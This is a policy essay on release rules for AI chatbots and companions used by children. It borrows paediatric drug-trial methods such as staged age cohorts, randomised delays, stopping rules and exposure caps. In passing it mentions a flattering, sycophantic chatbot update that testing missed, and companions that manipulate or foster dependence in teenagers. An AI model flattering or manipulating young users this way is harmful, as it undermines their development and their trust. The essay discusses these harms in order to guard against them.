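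Australia left chatbots out of its social media age limit, but since March 2026 industry codes have required companion chatbot services to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors. These codes, like most of California's law, regulate what a chatbot may say to a child.

The EU's new toy safety rules come closer to addressing children's development, because they will require manufacturers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. The rules don't apply until August 2030, when a child who gets a talking toy at age three this month will be six.

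## Release rules for users who are still developing

Hardly any of these laws require a company to find out how its product affects children's development over several years. Drug companies have faced that question for decades, and regulators have worked out a procedure for answering it. Software companies could adopt much, but not all, of that procedure.

### How medicines reach children

Companies usually test a new medicine on adults first. The FDA's *E11 Clinical Investigation of Medicinal Products in the Pediatric Population* (2000), an international guideline that the American regulator adopted, explains that developers abandon many compounds after early adult trials show that the compounds do not work or have unacceptable side effects. Testing those compounds on children at the same time would expose them needlessly. More generally, researchers should not seek information from a vulnerable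 group if they can get it from less vulnerable people who can consent.

How soon a drug is tested in children depends on how much they lose by waiting. For a life-threatening disease with no good treatment, trials in children begin soon after the first safety data and some evidence of benefit. For a milder condition, they usually begin in the later phases of adult testing or, if there is a safety concern, after many adults have used the marketed drug. Regulatory Focus (2024) reports a gap of 7 to 10 years between when a drug is approved for adults and when information about children is added to its label. An official concept paper attributes the gap to regulators' differing rules about how far adult results apply to children.

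When adult trials and existing animal studies leave a worrying gap in the evidence, researchers may give a drug to young animals. FDA's *S11 Nonclinical Safety Testing in Support of Development of Pediatric Pharmaceuticals* (2021) gives most weight to the age of the youngest patients and to any suspected effect on organs that are still developing. Suppose a drug might affect the brain, and doctors would give it to children over two for only ten days. Researchers might still dose rats from weaning to maturity, because parts of the brain develop at different times and a short course could coincide with any of them. After the last dose, they monitor the animals to see whether effects fade, persist or get worse, and whether new ones appear. They can test learning and memory properly only once the animals have matured.

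Companies can avoid some trials in children by showing that adult results also apply to children. FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) bases the evidence required on how similar the two groups are. If the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are all very similar, a company may only need to find the dose that produces the same level of the drug in children's blood as in adults'. If they are less similar, it may need a randomised trial. Regulators once generally refused to infer safety in children from adult results, but now accept this in part. However, adult trials cannot detect harms that occur only in children. For example, corticosteroids can slow the growth of children who have not reached puberty.

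Trials can also start with older children and move down to younger ones, as FDA's *E11(R1) Addendum* (2018) suggests where safety concerns justify it. Researchers should measure development before treatment starts and plan regular follow-up from the outset, because small, short trials are unlikely to reveal harms specific to children. The addendum also warns that age in years can be a poor guide to maturity.

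### What carries over to software

Adult use can reveal a chatbot's dangerous replies, its security faults and some of the ways it manipulates people. It is unlikely to reveal whether an AI companion interferes with learning to make friends, because adults have already learned this. Similarly, giving a corticosteroid to adults would not reveal that it can slow children's growth.

Software companies could measure children before they start using a product, release it to older children before younger ones, and keep measuring after use ends. The last step is especially valuable because it can show whether harm lasts, which a company can't learn by measuring only current users. If a 15-year-old's friendships recover within six months of losing an AI companion, for example, the harm was probably not permanent.

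Animal studies transfer poorly to companion chatbots because animals can't use them. Experiments on isolated mice can show what happens to an animal that goes without company, and tests with simulated teenagers can show how a chatbot behaves, but neither can show whether the chatbot causes real teenagers to go without company.

Software also has no fixed dose. A user might spend an hour with an AI companion joking or confiding in it, so researchers would need to record what users talk about and what they would otherwise have been doing, as well as how long they spend.

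The greatest difficulty is that a chatbot may change every month, while a drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that contain AI. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new application.

A chatbot company could similarly hold constant the features most likely to affect development and keep updating everything else. Neugnot-Cerioli identified several candidates by consulting companies, specialists and young people: the chatbot's personality, how readily it validates users, how often it reminds them that it is not a person, and whether it remembers them. Changing one of these would start a new trial. A new underlying model would only have to pass the same behavioural tests as the old one. This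 approach would still miss some harmful changes. The flattering GPT-4o update added no feature, and OpenAI released it after its tests had missed the problem.

Developers also have little age-specific guidance. The FDA's guideline divides childhood into five stages, from premature babies to adolescents. Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood* reviewed more than 30 policy documents on AI and children and found that most recommendations treat everyone from birth to 17 as one group. Only about 5% of the coverage concerned how children form relationships with AI characters, while about 66% concerned matters such as privacy, bias and basic safety.

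### When researchers may run a pilot on children

American rules on research with children come mainly from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under HHS's *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), an independent ethics board must approve a study and check that researchers will seek a parent's permission and, if the child is mature enough, the child's assent. Assent means actively agreeing, so a 13-year-old who doesn't object has not necessarily assented. The FDA adds that researchers may need to ask again as a child matures, and to obtain full consent when she reaches adulthood.

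The risk to the child and the child's potential benefit determine what a board may approve. Research is easiest to approve when it poses minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine advised boards to judge this by the normal experiences of average, healthy children. But this standard works badly for a popular product. If most 13-year-olds already talk to chatbots, a company could argue that doing so is part of daily life and therefore minimal risk. A harmful product would then seem safer and become easier to test simply because more children used it.

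A board may approve more than minimal risk if the study could directly benefit the child, the benefit justifies the risk, and no available alternative offers a better balance of the two. If the study offers no prospect of direct benefit, the risk may be only slightly above minimal, and the study must promise vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the children have. In that case, both parents must normally give permission. According to HHS's *Children*, the head of the department can also approve studies that fit none of these categories but address a serious problem for children, after consulting experts and the public.

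Under these rules, the easiest companion pilot to approve would enrol lonely teenagers, who may benefit most from a companion but also be harmed most by it. A lonely 13-year-old might benefit directly, so a board could approve her participation if the companion looked at least as promising as an alternative such as a school counsellor. A classmate with good friends has less to gain and no condition to study, so her participation would be harder to approve.

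### Why a release faces less scrutiny than a trial

The HHS rules apply only to research that the department conducts or supports, and the FDA has parallel rules for the products it regulates. A university with a federal grant would need an ethics board's approval to give a companion to 3,000 teenagers, but a company could give the same companion to 2.4 million without it, because selling a product is not legally research. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) similarly compares the iPhone, which went straight on sale, with a new cancer drug, which would have needed about a decade of trials.

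Some of this difference is reasonable. Customers choose a product and can usually stop using it, most software changes are harmless, and an ethics review of every change would stop companies from fixing faults quickly. But a 13-year-old's choice carries less weight than an adult's, and being able to stop using a product does not undo a lasting injury.

The difference may also discourage companies from studying their products' effects. A company looks as if it is experimenting on children when it gives its product to half the schools and studies the result, but not when it gives the product to every school and studies nothing. In 16 studies published in 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone.

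Van de Poel avoids this problem by treating the introduction of any little-known technology as an experiment, whatever the company calls it. Individual consent does not work well for such experiments because a technology can affect people who never use it, and requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto. Van de Poel therefore calls for approval by a democratically legitimate body. He also says people should know about the experiment, have some say in how it runs and when it stops, and be able to withdraw from it.

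The experimenters should also first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, decide who is responsible for monitoring and stopping the experiment, and compensate people for harm that nobody can reverse. Van de Poel presents all of these conditions as duties that a stronger moral reason can override, rather than as a checklist. A typical chatbot release would still fall well short of them, because no public body approves it, its young users have no say in it, and nobody has agreed in advance to compensate them.

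Likely harm is a better basis for scrutiny than whether a project is called research. A new font needs no review, but a product designed to form a lasting relationship with 13-year-olds should meet at least the standard a university would have to meet to test it on them.

### Limiting exposure while evidence arrives

An exposure cap limits how many children may use a product until researchers have followed the first users for as long as the suspected harm takes to appear. The cap should be the smallest number of users needed to detect the harm. It should count everyone who has ever used the product, because otherwise a company could expose more children than the cap allows by replacing its users.

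A cap on the number of users makes all other children wait, and a small company may not survive several years on a few thousand users. A cap also protects children poorly if twenty rival companies each have one. If a harm appears only at age 25, no company will wait twelve years to check for it, so the regulator has to rely on earlier measurements and accept that they may be misleading.

Randomised delay creates the comparison group that researchers of social media lacked. A lottery decides which schools or regions get the product now and which get it later. The second group has to wait, but if the company has to expand gradually anyway, choosing the order by lottery adds little further delay.

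A lottery could also separate the effects of age and duration, which the Romanian adoption study could not. Some schools could offer a companion to pupils aged 13 and 14, and others to pupils aged 15 and 16. Both groups would use it for two years. If the group that started younger had more difficulty long after both had stopped, starting age would be the likely reason.

The method is less able to detect harm if children in the delayed schools find a substitute. Suppose 60% of pupils in the first schools use the companion, while 20% in the delayed schools use something similar. Use then differs by only 40 percentage points between the groups. If the harm to each user were 0.1 standard deviations, the group averages would differ by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the study would need about six times as many pupils to detect that as to detect a difference of 0.1.

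Stopping rules state in advance which results will pause or end a release. They matter because a company that has built a product, hired staff and attracted users will find reasons to continue. Good rules cover isolated disasters, gradual deterioration and failure to deliver the promised benefit. If the American doctors who prescribed DES had followed a rule to stop when a treatment didn't work, they would have stopped in 1953, when a trial showed that it did not prevent miscarriage.

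Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a product has no effect and researchers check the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect at least once. Stricter thresholds reduce that risk but let a real harm continue for longer. The rules can also miss a harm that nobody thought to measure. Stopping suddenly can hurt users who have become attached to the product, so the company should plan the withdrawal before the first child starts using it.

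### Keeping control after release

Many families never change a product's settings, so turning a risky feature off by default protects children whose parents know nothing about it. A company can also turn memory on by default for a random half of the families who agree to take part in a study, to find out whether it makes teenagers more dependent. But turning a feature off also removes its benefits. For example, a tutoring app with no memory of past lessons can't detect that a pupil keeps making the same mistake with fractions. Defaults don't protect a child with an adult account, and they do little if the app keeps prompting parents to change them.

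Independent researchers need the company's records of use as well as their own surveys, because teenagers are poor judges of how long they spend on an app. Access lets outsiders check the company's conclusions and look for harms the company would prefer not to find. It also puts privacy at risk, since a 14-year-old's conversations may include things she has told nobody else. For many questions, researchers need only the length and time of each session and a broad category of topic, which they could analyse in a secure facility without taking copies away. But a company can supply incomplete records or end the arrangement when the results look bad, so access should be a condition of release, and the researchers should control what they publish.

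Under time-limited approval, permission to offer the product expires unless the company presents the evidence it promised. Delay then hurts the company, which otherwise has little reason to hurry a study that might end its sales. Investors will dislike the uncertainty, and children may lose a product that was good for them because the company missed a deadline.

An expiry date is useful only if the regulator is willing to enforce it after millions of children have started using the product. Drug regulation shows how such deadlines can fail. The FDA approves some urgently needed drugs on early measurements and requires companies to confirm the benefit later. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those were past their planned completion date.

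Somebody also has to pay for follow-up if the company loses interest or goes out of business. Following 6,000 people for twelve years at $200 each per year would cost $14.4 million, or $6 for each child in a year group of 2.4 million users. The company could pay this into an independent fund before release. Even with funding, the study may not produce an answer. If 8% of participants drop out each year, only about 2,200 will remain after twelve years, and those with the worst difficulties may be the most likely to leave. Any answer will also come too late to protect the participants, though the fund could pay for treatment if they need it.

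### Evaluating AI by stage of life

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose organising tests of AI models by the user's age. They argue that developers test their systems against an imagined typical adult and so miss harms to many other users. They list five things that change over a lifetime: how well a person understands what the AI is, how easily she can stop using it, whether she is still learning the skill she hands over to it, how much damage she can do by acting on a wrong answer, and how likely the AI is to replace other people in her life.

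A table shows which of these matter most in each of six stages, from early childhood to old age. For ages 13 to 17, the main concerns are difficulty stopping, skills that are still forming, and AI taking the place of other people. Evaluators would measure, for example, how long a teenager takes to end a session and how her time with AI compares with her time with people.

Independent bodies would test products with simulated users to find faults on a large scale. Human experts, including developmental psychologists, would then investigate these faults. After release, evaluators would monitor real use against a separate baseline for each age group, because a very long session may be normal for an adult but a sign of dependence in an adolescent.

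Monitoring each age group separately is the most valuable part of the proposal, because an average over all users can hide a change among 14-year-olds. It would also differ greatly from current practice. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for monitoring after release.

The proposal is not yet a release rule. Its main measure is coverage, the share of risks in the table for which evaluators have a test, a baseline and a threshold for raising the alarm. A product could have full coverage and still fail every test. Williams and Scurrell set no thresholds and do not say which results should stop a release. They also do not require a comparison group, so if monitoring showed that teenagers were spending less time with friends, evaluators would not know whether the chatbot was responsible.

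Williams and Scurrell describe their categories as hypotheses that still need testing. They are too cautious in saying that research on handing skills over to machines has not extended to people who are still learning those skills, since the Turkish trial and the Chinese study of homework both examined such learners. The problem with their recommendation to replace simple age limits with developmental risk classes is that a company would have to know much more about each child than her date of birth.

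### A companion for ages 13 to 15

Suppose a regulator could set conditions on chatbot releases, and in January 2027 a company applied to offer the companion from the opening case to 13- to 15-year-olds. The numbers below are illustrative.

The company first has to name a benefit. It says that lonely teenagers will feel less alone and find it easier to make friends. If its only claim were that they would enjoy the companion, the regulator should refuse the release, because teenagers have many less risky ways to enjoy themselves.

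Researchers then gather what evidence they can without exposing any more young teenagers. They study adults and adolescents who already use companions and test the product on simulated users. During 2027, a few hundred volunteers aged 16 and 17 use it under close supervision. This should reveal dangerous replies and how users react when the companion ends, but it will not settle whether the companion is safe for 13-year-olds.

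The main pilot starts in January 2028 in 120 schools. In each, 50 families with a 13-year-old agree to take part, and the child assents. The researchers choose 60 schools by lottery to receive the companion, so 3,000 children can use it, or one in 800 of a year group of 2.4 million users. All 120 schools get the same extra counselling. The children use the companion for two years. The researchers then withdraw it gradually, as they have already done with the older volunteers, and the children go without it for six months. By then the pupils in the delayed schools are 15 and nearly too old for the product. The delay is therefore close to a refusal, and the researchers should tell these pupils' families so at the start.

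The main outcome is how well pupils make and keep friends, according to teachers and classmates. If 90% of the first group use the companion and 20% of the delayed group find something similar, the pilot can reliably detect a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations among users. (This assumes that 2% of the variation lies between schools and that scores before and after correlate at 0.7.)

An independent committee checks the results every six months and can stop the pilot early. When the pilot ends in mid-2030, the committee applies rules that everyone agreed on before the start.

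| Evidence | Expand | Hold | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness in the second year of use | Clearly lower than in the delayed schools | Lower, but possibly by chance | No improvement |
| Friendship skills six months after stopping | Results rule out an average loss of 0.1 standard deviations | Results fit both no loss and a loss of 0.1 | A clear loss remains |
| Friendship skills of the loneliest quarter | Results rule out a loss of 0.2 | Results fit both no loss and a loss of 0.2 | A clear loss remains |
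| Replies to users in crisis | No serious fault, or one that the company has fixed and retested | A serious fault is still under review | A serious fault returns after the company has fixed it |

The release expands only if the evidence meets every condition in the "Expand" column, and any result in the "End" column ends it. A companion with no effect on friendship skills would pass the main test of those skills about 77% of the time, while one that really caused a loss of 0.1 would pass only about 2.5% of the time. The rule therefore delays nearly a quarter of harmless companions to catch nearly all those that do this much harm.

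A hold means no new children start while researchers collect more evidence. It needs a time limit, because otherwise it becomes a ban that nobody has to justify. The company could run one more pilot of the same size, which would reduce the margin of error on the main result from about 0.07 to 0.05.

If the evidence supports expansion, 30,000 children in randomly chosen regions use the companion from mid-2030 to mid-2033. The main purpose of this stage is to find rarer harms. If none of the 30,000 suffers a particular serious injury, its true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. The regulator can then approve the companion for all 13- to 15-year-olds for four years, with memory and notifications off unless a parent turns them on. The pilot would have to test those defaults, since results from a companion without memory are weak evidence about one with it.

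The company continues to follow users throughout. The first users turn 18 in 2033, 21 in 2036 and 25 in 2040. Approval expires in 2037, so the company must present the results from age 21 to renew it. If a lasting harm appears at any age, the company stops admitting new users, gradually withdraws the companion from current ones and pays for help for users already affected.

This schedule is slow enough that someone who is 13 in January 2027 will be 19 before the companion becomes generally available. If the companion turns out to help, several year groups will have missed it. The earlier two-cohort example favoured a pilot over a full release only when the risk of lasting harm exceeded a threshold of roughly 8% to 16%, depending on how soon a full release would reveal the harm. A regulator with good reason to put the risk at 3% should therefore move faster, but nobody has evidence that would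 justify such a low estimate of the risk from a companion for 13-year-olds.

The schedule would also achieve little if it applied only to products that companies call companions. As Neugnot-Cerioli points out, a general chatbot can become a companion in private. The conditions should apply to any chatbot that remembers a young user, presents a lasting personality and encourages her to return for company.

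### A homework tutor for the same pupils

A tutor that gives hints in mathematics could reach the same pupils much sooner. The evidence is already better, because randomised trials of similar tools have found gains on average, and the most likely harm also shows sooner. In the Chinese study, a loss was visible in school exams within six months, and its full size was clear after about two years.

Refusing to release the tutor would also do less to protect pupils. Many already get answers from ordinary chatbots, and without the tutor they would often keep using these less careful tools. For a pupil with no other help, a delay of several years could itself cause a lasting loss.

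The company could recruit 200 schools and choose half by lottery to start in September 2027, while the rest wait a year. The tutor would ask pupils to attempt a problem before it helped. It could remember their mistakes, but it would have no personality designed to win their affection. If pupils using the tutor did at least as well in exams taken without AI as pupils in the waiting schools, the company could expand it to 2,000 schools in September 2028 and make it generally available a year later. By then the first pupils would have used it for two years.

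Homework marks rose in China while learning fell, so higher homework marks would not be a reason to expand the release. If homework marks improved but exam results did not, the company should hold the release and change how the tutor gives help. If exam results fell clearly and a redesign did not fix them, it should end the release. Researchers should also take the tutor away from some pupils for a month to see whether they still persist with unfamiliar problems. A loss of persistence might take longer to show than a fall in marks, so researchers would still need to follow the first pupils after they left school.

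The faster schedule applies only while the product remains a tutor. If an update lets it ask a pupil about her day, remember her quarrels and invite her back in the evening, the company should have to stop and test it as a companion.
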